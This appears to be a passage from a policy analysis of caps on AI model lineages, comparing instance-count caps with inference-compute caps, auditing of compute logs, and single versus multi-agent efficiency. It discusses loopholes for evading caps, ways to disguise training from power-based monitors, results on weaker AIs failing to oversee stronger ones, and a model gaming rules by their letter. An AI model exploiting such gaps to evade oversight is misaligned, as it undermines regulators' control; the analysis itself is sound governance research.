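Liability depends on identifying individuals correctly, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If the twins are equally happy whichever of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the punishment while Betty continues, so the law has to treat them as one. A fixed rule that each instance is a separate agent would fail in the second case, which may be the usual one among copies of a model.

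Their solution is an "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AIs. An A-corp acts through a digital certificate, holds its own property and pays for the harm it causes. Its AI managers would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals, since others might waste its money. In the long run, they argue, each surviving A-corp would behave like one coherent agent. The law would then deal with the A-corp, however many instances it contained.

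Registration and liability therefore require that someone can tell copies apart and trace them to an owner, but they don't require a limit on the number of copies. The argument for a limit has to rest on supervision or voting, where the harm comes from the number of copies itself.

Without a cap, copies could share a vote, or new copies could wait some years before voting, by which time they might have opinions of their own. Election officials could also give less weight to voters who closely resemble one another, but a movement could get around this by giving its copies different hobbies and the same politics. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, which would make the group the natural unit for voting. If every instance had a full vote and no cap applied, a party with a fixed amount of computing power would get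 the most votes by running the smallest minds that qualified. A cap on the number of copies would instead encourage it to make each permitted instance as large as possible.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as one copy, a weakness that no institution removes. Shiller's estimates of the computing power a mind might need include 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, and 1.4 × 10^12, which is what Llama-2 7B, a small language model, needs to process 100 tokens per second. The example lineage uses 10^19 operations per second, so it amounts to 10,000 minds by the first measure and about seven million by the second. In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2030, with 0.01% of the world's computing capacity going to digital minds, the same measures give about 62,000 or 44 million minds. A cap of 10,000 could therefore be generous or severe, depending on the size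 of instance its drafters had in mind.

### How an instance can grow

A developer that has reached a count cap has several ways to put more computing power into each instance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes ways to build a strong model without using more than 10^25 operations in training, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Some of these techniques also increase the computing power each instance uses without adding to the count.

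The most direct way to enlarge each instance is to replace the model with a larger successor. As models get larger, training compute rises faster than the compute used per token, because developers usually train larger models on proportionally more data. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that compute per token is roughly proportional to the square root of training compute. By this rule, a successor that uses 10 times as much compute per token takes about 100 times as much to train, and one that uses 100 times as much takes about 10,000 times as much. Few developers could afford to enlarge their instances a hundredfold this way alone.

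In model expansion, a developer adds new weights to a model it has already trained and then trains the enlarged model, which learns faster than a new one because parts of it already work. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the computing power for training. The same method saved 76% on the image-recognition model DeiT-B, and 60% and 39% on the language models GPT-Base and BERT-Base. If savings of 20% to 76% held for a tenfold enlargement, training would take 24 to 80 times the computing power used for the original, instead of 100 times. That is a large extrapolation, since these models are small by current standards, and in one experiment the starting model was already half as big as the final one. The enlarged model plainly belongs to the same lineage as the original, because it contains the old weights.

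A developer can also have the model do more work on each answer without changing the model itself. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power per request gives about the same performance as 100 times as much training. Beyond that, most abilities level off, but mathematics and coding keep improving. In those two areas, 100,000 to a million times as much computing power per request is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training.

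Longer reasoning does not by itself raise an instance's operations per second. An instance that writes ten times as many tokens at the same speed takes ten times as long and uses the same number of chips. To use more chips at once, it has to write faster or work on several drafts in parallel. Writing speed is limited because a language model normally needs each token before it can compute the next, but this does not limit the number of parallel drafts. A developer can have the model write 100 answers to one question and keep the best. The drafts are separate texts written for the same task, so whoever defines an instance has to decide whether they count as 100 instances or one. If they count as one, a developer can make every instance use 100 times as much compute at once without any further training.

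Sub-agents raise the same problem on a larger scale. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, says that one session can run 20 sub-agents at once by default, nested up to three levels deep. Users can change that limit, and it does not apply in one mode. Arbel and colleagues mention a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If a regulator counts each session as one instance, a cap of 10,000 permits 210,000 running agents at 20 sub-agents per session, and just over a million at 100. If the regulator counts every agent, the same cap permits only 476 sessions with 20 sub-agents each, or 99 sessions with 100.

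A stricter definition of an instance can therefore account for sub-agents and parallel drafts, but not for larger or faster models. One instance of a model with ten times as many active weights is still one instance under any reasonable definition. A developer facing a strict definition could also give a single instance several tasks in one long context, up to the model's context limit.

### The example lineage at 10 and 100 times the size

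The table shows what happens if the example lineage keeps its 10,000 instances and enlarges each one. The power figures assume 700 watts per H100, the chip's rated maximum, and leave out cooling and other equipment. The last row assumes that 99 other lineages stay at 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

| | Original size | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
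| H100-equivalents in use | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Operations per second | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 |
| Chip-hours per day | 240,000 | 2.4 million | 24 million |
| Power for the chips | 7 megawatts | 70 megawatts | 700 megawatts |
| Share of all lineages' compute | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The middle column is more worrying in practice. A hundredfold increase would take a million H100-equivalents, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, so it would be hard to hide and hard to pay for. A tenfold increase would take less than 6% of that capacity. A developer could reach it with a model three times as large that writes a little over three times as fast. By the square-root rule, the larger model would cost about nine times as much to train as the old one, or less with model expansion.

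### Whether larger instances are easier to watch

A defender of count caps can accept all this and reply that growth of this kind does less harm than copying. If ten thousand large instances use as much computing power as a million small ones, each of 100 supervisors would have 100 large instances to follow instead of 10,000 small ones. There would also be fewer logs to read, fewer credentials to revoke and, if every instance raises requests at the same rate, a hundredth as many requests to review.

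The reply is right about that comparison, but it doesn't show that growth is safe. A lineage that enlarges its instances under a count cap had 10,000 of them to begin with, so its supervisors still have the same number to watch, and each instance is doing more.

The extra load on the supervisor includes more than additional text to read. If an instance runs 20 sub-agents under one entry in the register, the supervisor may see one holder of a set of permissions when there are 21, as the Codex results suggest. If the instance runs a stronger model, the supervisor may become less able to tell good work from bad.

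*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how quickly that last problem grows when weaker AIs supervise stronger ones. It treats oversight as a game between the two and gives each player an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. In an ordinary Elo contest, a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten times in eleven. The study considers chains of oversight in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one, and estimates how often the overseers succeed across a gap of 400 points:

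| Game | Overseers succeed |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the supervised system is stronger still. The figures come from curves fitted to the results of games between AIs, so they are a poor guide to the exact odds for a human supervisor. They also don't measure how many Elo points a developer gains by making an instance ten times larger. But the overseers usually lost in three of the four games, which is evidence against the idea that a few strong systems are easy to supervise because there are few of them.

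The best defence of the reply may be that supervisors don't have to follow everything. Under AULA, the responsible person writes the rules in advance and sees only the cases they leave open, and so could manage far more instances than someone who reads every log. The limit on requests would also catch some kinds of growth, since an instance that works ten times as fast will probably raise more requests each day. It would miss others, because a stronger model may ask for help less often, either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it has become better at staying within the letter of the rules. The formula R/e then allows more copies of it.

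## Limiting total inference compute

A compute cap lets a lineage choose how many instances it runs and how large they are, and limits only the total. If c₁(t), c₂(t), …, c_N(t) are the operations per second that its N instances use at time t, the cap requires that

c₁(t) + c₂(t) + … + c_N(t) ≤ C_max at every time t.

When all instances have the same size c, this simplifies to N ≤ C_max / c. For the example lineage, C_max is 10^19 operations per second, which allows 10,000 instances of one H100-equivalent each. If the developer makes each instance ten times as large, the maximum falls to 1,000, and at 100 times the size it falls to 100.

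Under a compute cap, a lineage therefore can't raise its share of compute by enlarging its instances. The lineage that went from 50% to 80% of the compute by making its instances four times as large could still enlarge them, but it would have to shut down 7,500 of its 10,000 instances, and its share would stay at 50%.

If the developer switches to instances that each use a tenth of an H100-equivalent, the same compute budget can run 100,000 of them, and each of the 100 supervisors has to follow 1,000 instead of 100. A compute cap addresses concerns about resource use and selection better than concerns about voting or supervision.

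A cap on the total compute used over a period leaves room for bursts. A daily limit of 240,000 chip-hours matches the example lineage's normal rate, but the lineage could use it all in one hour on 240,000 chips. With a 30-day limit of 7.2 million chip-hours, it could run 300,000 chips for a day, at 30 times its normal size. A cap on the rate prevents such bursts but wastes some capacity, because demand falls at night and the lineage can't save unused compute for later. Averaging the rate over an hour or so would allow brief peaks and leave little room for a large burst.

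### Aguirre's limits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed limits on training and inference. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is smarter than people and acts on its own. Aguirre favours limits on computing power because a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. He proposes that governments forbid any AI output that took more than 10^27 operations in total to produce, and any system that runs at more than 10^20 operations per second. He describes both figures as starting points.

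The inference limit equals 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the compute of the whole example lineage. Companies would also have to report any model that used more than 10^25 operations in training or runs at more than 10^18 operations per second. Aguirre equates 10^18 operations per second to about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. But a B200 is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so 100 of them reach 10^18 only on much shorter numbers. If a law set the limit without specifying the number format, people could disagree by a factor of four about how much hardware it allowed.

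An inference limit would be a new kind of rule. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and the UK's emerging rules for the most advanced AI. All three address the computation used in training, and none imposes duties tied to inference.

To apply his limits, Aguirre must decide which computation counts toward each output. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. The graph covers the model's work on the answer, its training, the preparation of its training data and the work of any other model that supplied input. Tracing stops where a person made a significant change to the input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

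The inference rate is the computation added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. Training happened before both outputs, so it isn't included in the rate. Two instances' inference compute therefore isn't counted together just because they share weights.

Instances count as one system if they influence each other's work. If the example lineage's 10,000 instances pass results to one another, all their computation enters the graph of the final result, and the system runs at 10^19 operations per second. If they work on unrelated tasks, they are 10,000 separate systems, and each could grow 100,000-fold before reaching the limit.

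Keep the Future Human also offers a shortcut for a single model running at a steady rate, which is to use the total speed of the cluster it runs on. On the 72-chip rack that serves 870 conversations at once, the shortcut gives a figure about 870 times the definition's figure for one conversation, because changing one conversation doesn't affect the others.

With either method, the limit applies to each system, so it suits the aim of limiting peak capability. It doesn't limit a lineage's total compute, because operators may run as many systems as they can find chips for. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 would have been enough for 17 systems at the limit. Aguirre limits each system because the purpose is to prevent a runaway superintelligence, not to limit how far a model spreads.

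His limit on total operations does restrict a lineage in one case, when its agents keep building on their own output without significant human input. All their earlier computation then counts toward the limit. If the example lineage worked as a single team in this way, it would reach 10^27 operations after about three years, or sooner with its training included. A person would then need to contribute something new before it could continue.

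To limit a whole lineage, a regulator must add up the rates of all the systems that run the lineage's models, whoever operates them. This requires records from every operator, a rule for deciding which models belong to the lineage, and a common unit for the rates.

### Choosing a unit

The main candidate units for the limit are operations, chip-hours, energy and tokens. Suppose each token takes 10^13 operations' worth of chip time, so an instance with one H100-equivalent processes 100 tokens per second. The table shows the example lineage's daily use in each unit, at 700 watts per H100-equivalent. It also shows how that use changes if the developer keeps the 10,000 instances but switches to a model that needs ten times as much compute per token, or keeps the model and moves it to chips that use half as much energy.

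| Unit | Original lineage | Ten times the compute per token | Chips that use half the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8.6 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| H100-equivalent chip-hours | 240,000 | 2.4 million | 240,000 |
| Energy for the chips | 168 MWh | 1,680 MWh | 84 MWh |
| Tokens | 86 billion | 86 billion | 86 billion |

Under a cap set at the original level in any of the first three units, the developer could run the larger model only with fewer instances. Under a token cap, the lineage could keep processing 86 billion tokens a day while using 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, so a token cap reopens the growth loophole.

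A token cap would still restrict faster writing, parallel drafts and sub-agents, because they all use more tokens. Of the two tenfold increases that made the example lineage 100 times larger, it would block the faster processing but not the larger model. The main remaining obstacle would be the cost of training that model, which the square-root rule puts at about 100 times that of the original.

Tokens are also a poor measure of work done. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for AI inference and adjusted them for model quality. The adjusted price fell by about half each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models used more tokens per task. A token budget that was generous for older models could be tight for models that reason at length.

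Token caps are also hard to apply to coding agents, which send the same text many times. In a test that replays the work of such agents, Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports an average input of roughly 27,000 tokens per request, while the outputs are often only a few hundred. The server's KV cache lets it fully process only the new part of each input. Counting the repeated text toward the cap would therefore include computation that the server had mostly avoided, but leaving it out would ignore that an agent with a long history takes up much more memory than one with a short history.

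Energy is easier for an outsider to measure, but chips keep getting more efficient. Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while giving each a minimum speed. Forkast, a news site, reported the first results for an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at a minimum of 20 tokens per second per agent. Nvidia's GB300 rack served 91,507 agents per megawatt, roughly 20 times as many as the older H200, and AMD's MI355X served 3,551. A cap of seven megawatts would allow about 640,000 of these agents on the newest Nvidia chips, 32,000 on the H200 and 25,000 on the AMD chips. Some of the gap may come from software, since Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and AMD systems.

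An energy cap would need regular tightening to keep its effect as chips improve. Caps on chip-hours or operations would be less affected, but they depend on how regulators convert between chip types. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines H100-equivalents by processing performance, which it describes as most relevant to training but also a strong proxy for inference. The proxy has since become weaker. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by their operations per second. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that, by this index, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work at the end of the year as at the start.

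Unusual chip designs make conversion even harder. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of chips built for tensor contractions, which are operations on large blocks of numbers. Each operation on such a chip does more computation per unit of data than an operation on an ordinary GPU, so the two chips' operations per second are not directly comparable.

If the conversion rates stayed fixed, a lineage could gain inference compute without exceeding its cap by moving to chips that the rates undervalued. Regulators could prevent most of this by basing the rates on measured inference speed and revising them every year or so. H100-equivalent chip-hours, converted this way, look like the best unit for a lineage cap, with energy use as a check on the total. Better algorithms would still let a lineage do more with the same chip-hours.

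### Requests and tokens in commercial services

AI companies already limit their customers' use in ways that resemble the two caps. A limit on requests per minute restricts how many pieces of work a customer may start, whatever their size, and a limit on tokens per minute restricts the total amount of work. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a customer who may send 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. If each request is 100 tokens, the customer reaches the request limit after only 2,000 tokens. With a request limit alone, the customer could get far more work done by writing longer requests. The token limit restricts 20 requests to an average of at most 7,500 tokens each.

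Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists these per-minute maximums for three Claude models. The last column is input tokens divided by requests.

| Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Requests | Input tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2 million | 400,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2 million | 400,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Fable 5.x | 500,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 | 125 |

If a customer sent all 4,000 permitted requests to Fable in a minute, the requests could average only 125 input tokens each. Coding agents send much more. At 27,000 input tokens per request, and if every token counts toward the token limit, that limit allows about 18 requests a minute to Fable and 74 to Opus 5.5, so the request limit has almost no effect on this kind of work.

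Fable has the same request limit as Opus 5.5 but a quarter of its token limits. This could be because a Fable token takes about four times as much computation, or because demand for the two models differs. By setting lower token limits for larger models, a company can make token limits work roughly like a compute cap. A regulator could try to do the same, but would need to know how much computation each model uses per token, and companies often keep the size of their models secret.

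The same limits also contain a small version of a lineage budget. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud, says that Opus 4.7, 4.6, 4.5 and earlier Opus models share one combined limit, so a customer can't get a larger allowance by spreading requests across them. But Anthropic gives Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 separate limits, so a customer who used all three Opus allowances would get six million input tokens a minute instead of two million. A lineage cap would have the same weakness if each new generation of a model came with a new budget.

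These limits apply to individual customers. Anthropic could double the number of Claude instances at work by signing up twice as many customers, without changing any limit.

### Measuring what a lineage uses

To enforce a compute cap, somebody has to record which model used which chips, and for how long. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes a plan for such records. Each AI company would keep a database of every job run on its chips, with the chip-hours, type of chip and user. For inference, the database would also list the model and the number of tokens. For research jobs, it would identify the agent that started the job and any agents that the job started.

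The company would convert the chip-hours into a single unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs by purpose, and estimate how much of its capacity was idle. It might publish the results every two weeks, with its conversion rates and descriptions of randomly chosen projects, and an outside auditor would check them. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serve customers.

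In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) explains that the auditor must check that the chips it knows about are doing what the company says, and that the company isn't using chips the auditor doesn't know about. Unknown chips are a problem for any cap. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not hold up against companies with a strong motive to cheat, but they argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6% even then. This figure is a projection, since no auditor has yet tried the full system.

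An error of 6% may be tolerable for a whole company but too large for one lineage. If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, the error for a company with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the size of the example lineage. Auditors checking a lineage cap would need to measure the lineage itself to within a few percent.

Dean and Larsen designed their plan for a different purpose, to slow research that makes AI more capable. In a post of the same title on the blog of the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15% cap on this research from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year, but say that they are not very confident in any given detail. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) make clear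 that the cap is a percentage of the company's compute. A company that doubled its chips could therefore double the compute it uses for this research.

The plan could even help a lineage multiply. When the example company cuts its research, it uses the freed chips mainly to serve customers, and the share of its compute that serves them rises from 19% to 51%. At OpenAI's capacity, that would be an increase from about 330,000 to 890,000 H100-equivalents, all running instances of the company's models.

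The proposed database, however, holds most of the information needed to enforce a lineage cap. An auditor could select every inference job that ran one of the lineage's models, convert the chip-hours to a common unit and add them up. This avoids the hardest part of the original plan, since Dean and Larsen admit that research into capabilities is difficult to define crisply. The auditor also wouldn't need transcripts of what users wrote.

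The auditor would still need a rule about where inference ends and training begins. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Every attempt is inference, and Dean and Larsen classify this work as internal inference. It is safer for a lineage cap to count it, because otherwise a company could keep any number of instances running and describe their work as training.

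External measurements could provide a check on the logs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable, to record the current flowing to a GPU for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current while the chip was idle or doing inference, then used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When hidden training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

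The method needs an honest initial recording. If an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records what is normal, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a problem. An inspector enforcing an inference cap would also have to recognise inference that a company had declared as training, which is the reverse of Kimpson's problem. Measuring current would show that a chip was busy but probably not which lineage was using it.

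Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes building the metering into the hardware. Any cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would also receive data about the cluster's use. Aguirre suggests that the governor need not have access to the models or their data. This would protect trade secrets and privacy, but the governor could then measure how much a cluster computes and could not identify which models it runs. A lineage cap would at least require operators to prove the identity of each model.

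Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that 15 rely on technology that major companies already use in their products. But none of the 20 is adequate against a capable government that runs the models itself.

### Whose budget pays

Many organisations may run models from the same lineage. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives a high estimate for this computing of roughly 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and calls it debatable whether it should count as OpenAI's. A lineage cap would count these chips whoever owns them, because they run the same models. At the end of 2025, this could have added as many as about 435,000 H100-equivalents to the lineage's total.

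The operators then have to divide the budget. A developer that rents out its model could do this by contract, for example by keeping 6,000 of the example lineage's 10,000 H100-equivalents and licensing 1,000 to each of four cloud companies. Contracts don't work for open-weight models, because anyone can run them without the developer's permission. For these models, a regulator would have to issue permits directly to the operators, and each operator would be responsible for staying within its own.

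Modified models raise the question of when a new lineage begins. A rule in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines looks relevant. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the legal provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

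That rule decides who must meet the legal duties for the modified model, and it would work badly as a definition of a lineage. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, so a third is 700,000, which the example lineage uses in just under three days. If modification on this scale started a new lineage, the developer could use three days' worth of compute for further training and get a second budget of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Most fine-tuned models would stay in the original lineage, because fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with a little extra training and usually takes far less than a third of the original training compute.

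Keep the Future Human provides a stricter basis. It counts all the compute that went into the original model as part of a fine-tuned model's training compute. For a distilled model, which learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, it also counts the teacher's training compute. A regulator could use the same links to trace descent, treating a model as part of a lineage whenever the lineage's training appears in the model's causal graph.

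Taken literally, this would put almost every new model in the same lineage, because developers train on internet text, some of which other models generated. The rule needs a minimum degree of influence. One option is to include models that reuse a lineage's weights or that developers deliberately trained on its outputs.

A distilled model may also have several teachers. Suppose a student running on 1,000 H100-equivalents learned from two models in different lineages. If all of the student's compute counts against each lineage's limit, each is charged 1,000. If the lineages split it equally, each is charged 500, and a developer could reduce that to 100 by using ten teachers from ten lineages. Splitting the compute according to how much of the training data each teacher generated would make this harder, but would give the developer a reason to misreport the data.

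Charging in full has the opposite problem. A rival could buy access to a model, train a student on its answers without permission, and use up part of the original developer's budget. The developer would have to shut down its own instances to make room for a model it doesn't control. A regulator could instead require the student's operator to hold a permit from the lineage's budget, and order it to stop if it didn't have one.

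An agent whose lineage is at its limit could also pay for access to a model from another lineage, much as Lifland mentions that a company might use other companies' models for its own AI research. If compute is assigned by descent, it counts toward the lineage of the model that runs. This suits the aim of weakening selection, since that model gains the chips. Under the causal graph, it counts toward the system that paid for access, which suits the aim of limiting what a single system can do. A regulator with both aims would have to count the same chip-hours twice, once for the lineage of the model that runs and once for the system that uses the result.

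## One large model or many small ones on the same budget

Under a compute cap, the developer of a lineage decides how to divide the budget. It could run 10,000 small instances, 100 larger ones, or a single very large one. If large instances get more done per chip, developers who reach the cap have a reason to consolidate, and the cap may lead to a few very strong systems. If small instances get more done per chip, people will have many instances to supervise.

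### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a lineage runs n instances, each using s H100-equivalents, and has a budget of K, so that n × s = K. Let the value of its work be

V = n^a × s^b.

The exponent a describes how much it helps to have more instances, and b how much it helps to have larger ones. If a is 1, doubling the number of instances doubles the value. If a is 0.5, doubling them raises it about 1.4 times. The same goes for b and size. Since n = K / s,

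V = (K / s)^a × s^b = K^a × s^(b − a).

K is fixed, so instance size affects the value only through the last factor. If b is greater than a, the value rises with instance size, and the developer does best with one instance that uses the whole budget. If a is greater than b, the value falls with instance size, and the smallest instances that can do the work are best. If the exponents are equal, every split gives the same value.

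For the example lineage, K is 10,000 H100-equivalents:

| Instances | H100-equivalents each | V if a = 0.7, b = 0.5 | V if a = 0.5, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 631 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 251 | 251 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

These exponents are illustrative rather than measured. With a gap of 0.2 between them, halving the number of instances and doubling their size changes the value by less than 15%, but over the whole range the effect compounds to a factor of 6.3.

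Under the same formula, a developer limited to 10,000 instances, but with chips to spare, gains from enlarging them whenever b is above zero. Making each instance 100 times as large multiplies V by 100^b, which is 10 if b is 0.5 and about 25 if b is 0.7. Under a compute cap, the same enlargement means shutting down 99 of every 100 instances, so V changes by a factor of 100^(b − a). V falls by about 60% if a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, and grows to about 2.5 times its original value if those numbers are swapped. So enlarging instances under a compute cap raises V only when b is greater than a.

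Constant exponents always push the developer to one extreme, which is unrealistic because returns usually flatten. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) illustrates this with a version of Amdahl's law, a rule for how much faster a job gets when more processors share it. If a fraction F of the job can be split among N agents, and coordination leaves them working at efficiency E, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − F) + F / (N × E)).

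In its example, 80% of a code review can be split and the efficiency is also 80%. Two agents finish the review 1.43 times as fast as one agent doing the whole review, four agents 2.22 times, eight agents 3.08 times and 16 agents 3.81 times. The speedup can't exceed five times, however many agents are added. If value is proportional to speed, the exponent a is about 0.64 when going from two agents to four and only 0.31 when going from eight to 16. With b at 0.5, the developer should stop adding agents when a falls to 0.5, which happens here at five agents, and use any further compute to make those five larger. Both 80% figures are assumptions, but returns probably diminish in a similar way for most jobs that instances share.

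### Separate tasks and the number of copies

Instances often work on separate jobs. If 10,000 customers have unrelated questions, 10,000 instances can answer them all at once, and a is close to 1 until the questions run out. Consolidation is then better only if doubling an instance's size more than doubles the value of its answer, which seems unlikely for routine work.

For harder work, it may be worth running fewer copies with more compute each. Ord calculates that using 100 times the inference compute per copy would cut the example lineage from 10,000 instances to 100. He adds that one can equally think of the copies as slowing down. Amodei estimated that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would bring them to 0.1 to 1 times human speed. Either way, the amount of AI work done per day falls by the same factor.

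Ord sees some benefit in having fewer copies, because it would soften a new model's initial effect on the world. The first systems to match people might even cost more to run than human workers, so policymakers and safety researchers could study them before they were cheap enough to spread.

But a developer doesn't have to enlarge every instance. Ord points out that a developer can use 1,000 times more inference on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one. The example lineage could give 1,000 H100-equivalents to one such problem and still run 9,000 small instances, losing only a tenth of its routine work. A developer at its compute cap would probably choose a mix like this over either extreme in the table.

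### One agent against a team

When instances work on the same task, experiments can compare one agent with the whole budget to several agents that split it. In most of these experiments, all the agents run the same model, and the single agent's advantage is that it can reason for longer. The experiments therefore test the effect of longer reasoning more than the effect of a larger model.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team across 260 combinations of models, tasks and designs. They gave the single agent proportionally more rounds of work to compensate. On average the teams did 0.3% worse, but the results varied widely by task. On work like that of a junior financial analyst, the best team design raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Its agents could separately study news, company filings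 and operations, and a coordinator then combined what they found.

On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the success rate fell from 56.8% for one agent to 17.0% for the worst team design. These tasks are chains of short steps, such as looking up a recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the object. The teams assigned agents to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used up their budgets discussing it. In the model, a is high for the finance task and very low for the Minecraft task.

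Kim and colleagues also estimated that teams stop improving results once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain. However, they matched budgets only loosely. The teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, so teams would probably look worse under a strict compute cap.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more tightly. They gave a single agent and a whole team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while working out an answer. They tested four models and five team designs on questions that required combining several facts. The figures below show accuracy for the single agent and three of the team designs, averaged over all four models and two sets of questions.

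| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain of agents | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let C be everything that one agent has read and worked out, and M the message it passes to another agent. M comes from C, so it can't contain more information about the correct answer than C does. Whatever the second agent would decide after reading M, the first could decide by writing the same message to itself. An agent that uses its context perfectly therefore does at least as well as a team that passes messages.

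Real models don't use their context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the words in the context with random ones, the single agent still beat the chain of agents, but with 70% replaced, the chain clearly won. Teams of agents may do better when the material is so noisy that a single agent fails to pick out the relevant parts.

In the bottom rows of the table, a tenfold larger token allowance raised the single agent's accuracy by less than one percentage point, partly because models often stopped well before the limit. A developer or AI lineage with ten questions to answer would therefore do far better to give each question 1,000 tokens than to give one of them all 10,000. So even if one agent beats a team on every question, the best use of a large budget can still be to run many agents, each on its own question.

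*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts both writing and reading each message against a team's budget. If ten agents work in a chain, each thinking for 1,000 tokens and passing on a 200-token summary, they use 10,000 tokens for thinking and another 3,600 for the nine handovers. A single agent could use all 13,600 for thinking.

In customer service, the overhead was far larger. Yang and Shi's *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the team, one agent talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. The team was allowed about four times the tokens of a fairly long single-agent conversation, but it did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic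 checks, and tied in the other. The estimated average loss was 28 percentage points. In the most extreme case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3% of the telephone company's cases alone and 10.7% as a team. In two combinations, the single agent succeeded less than 45% of the time, so the rule from Kim and colleagues predicts a gain from using a team, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 points.

The team lost partly because of its design. Its coordinating agent couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to records, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A better team would lose by less. But even without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in the three combinations where the single agent was weakest, and in one of them it needed 5.5 times the single agent's tokens to do so.

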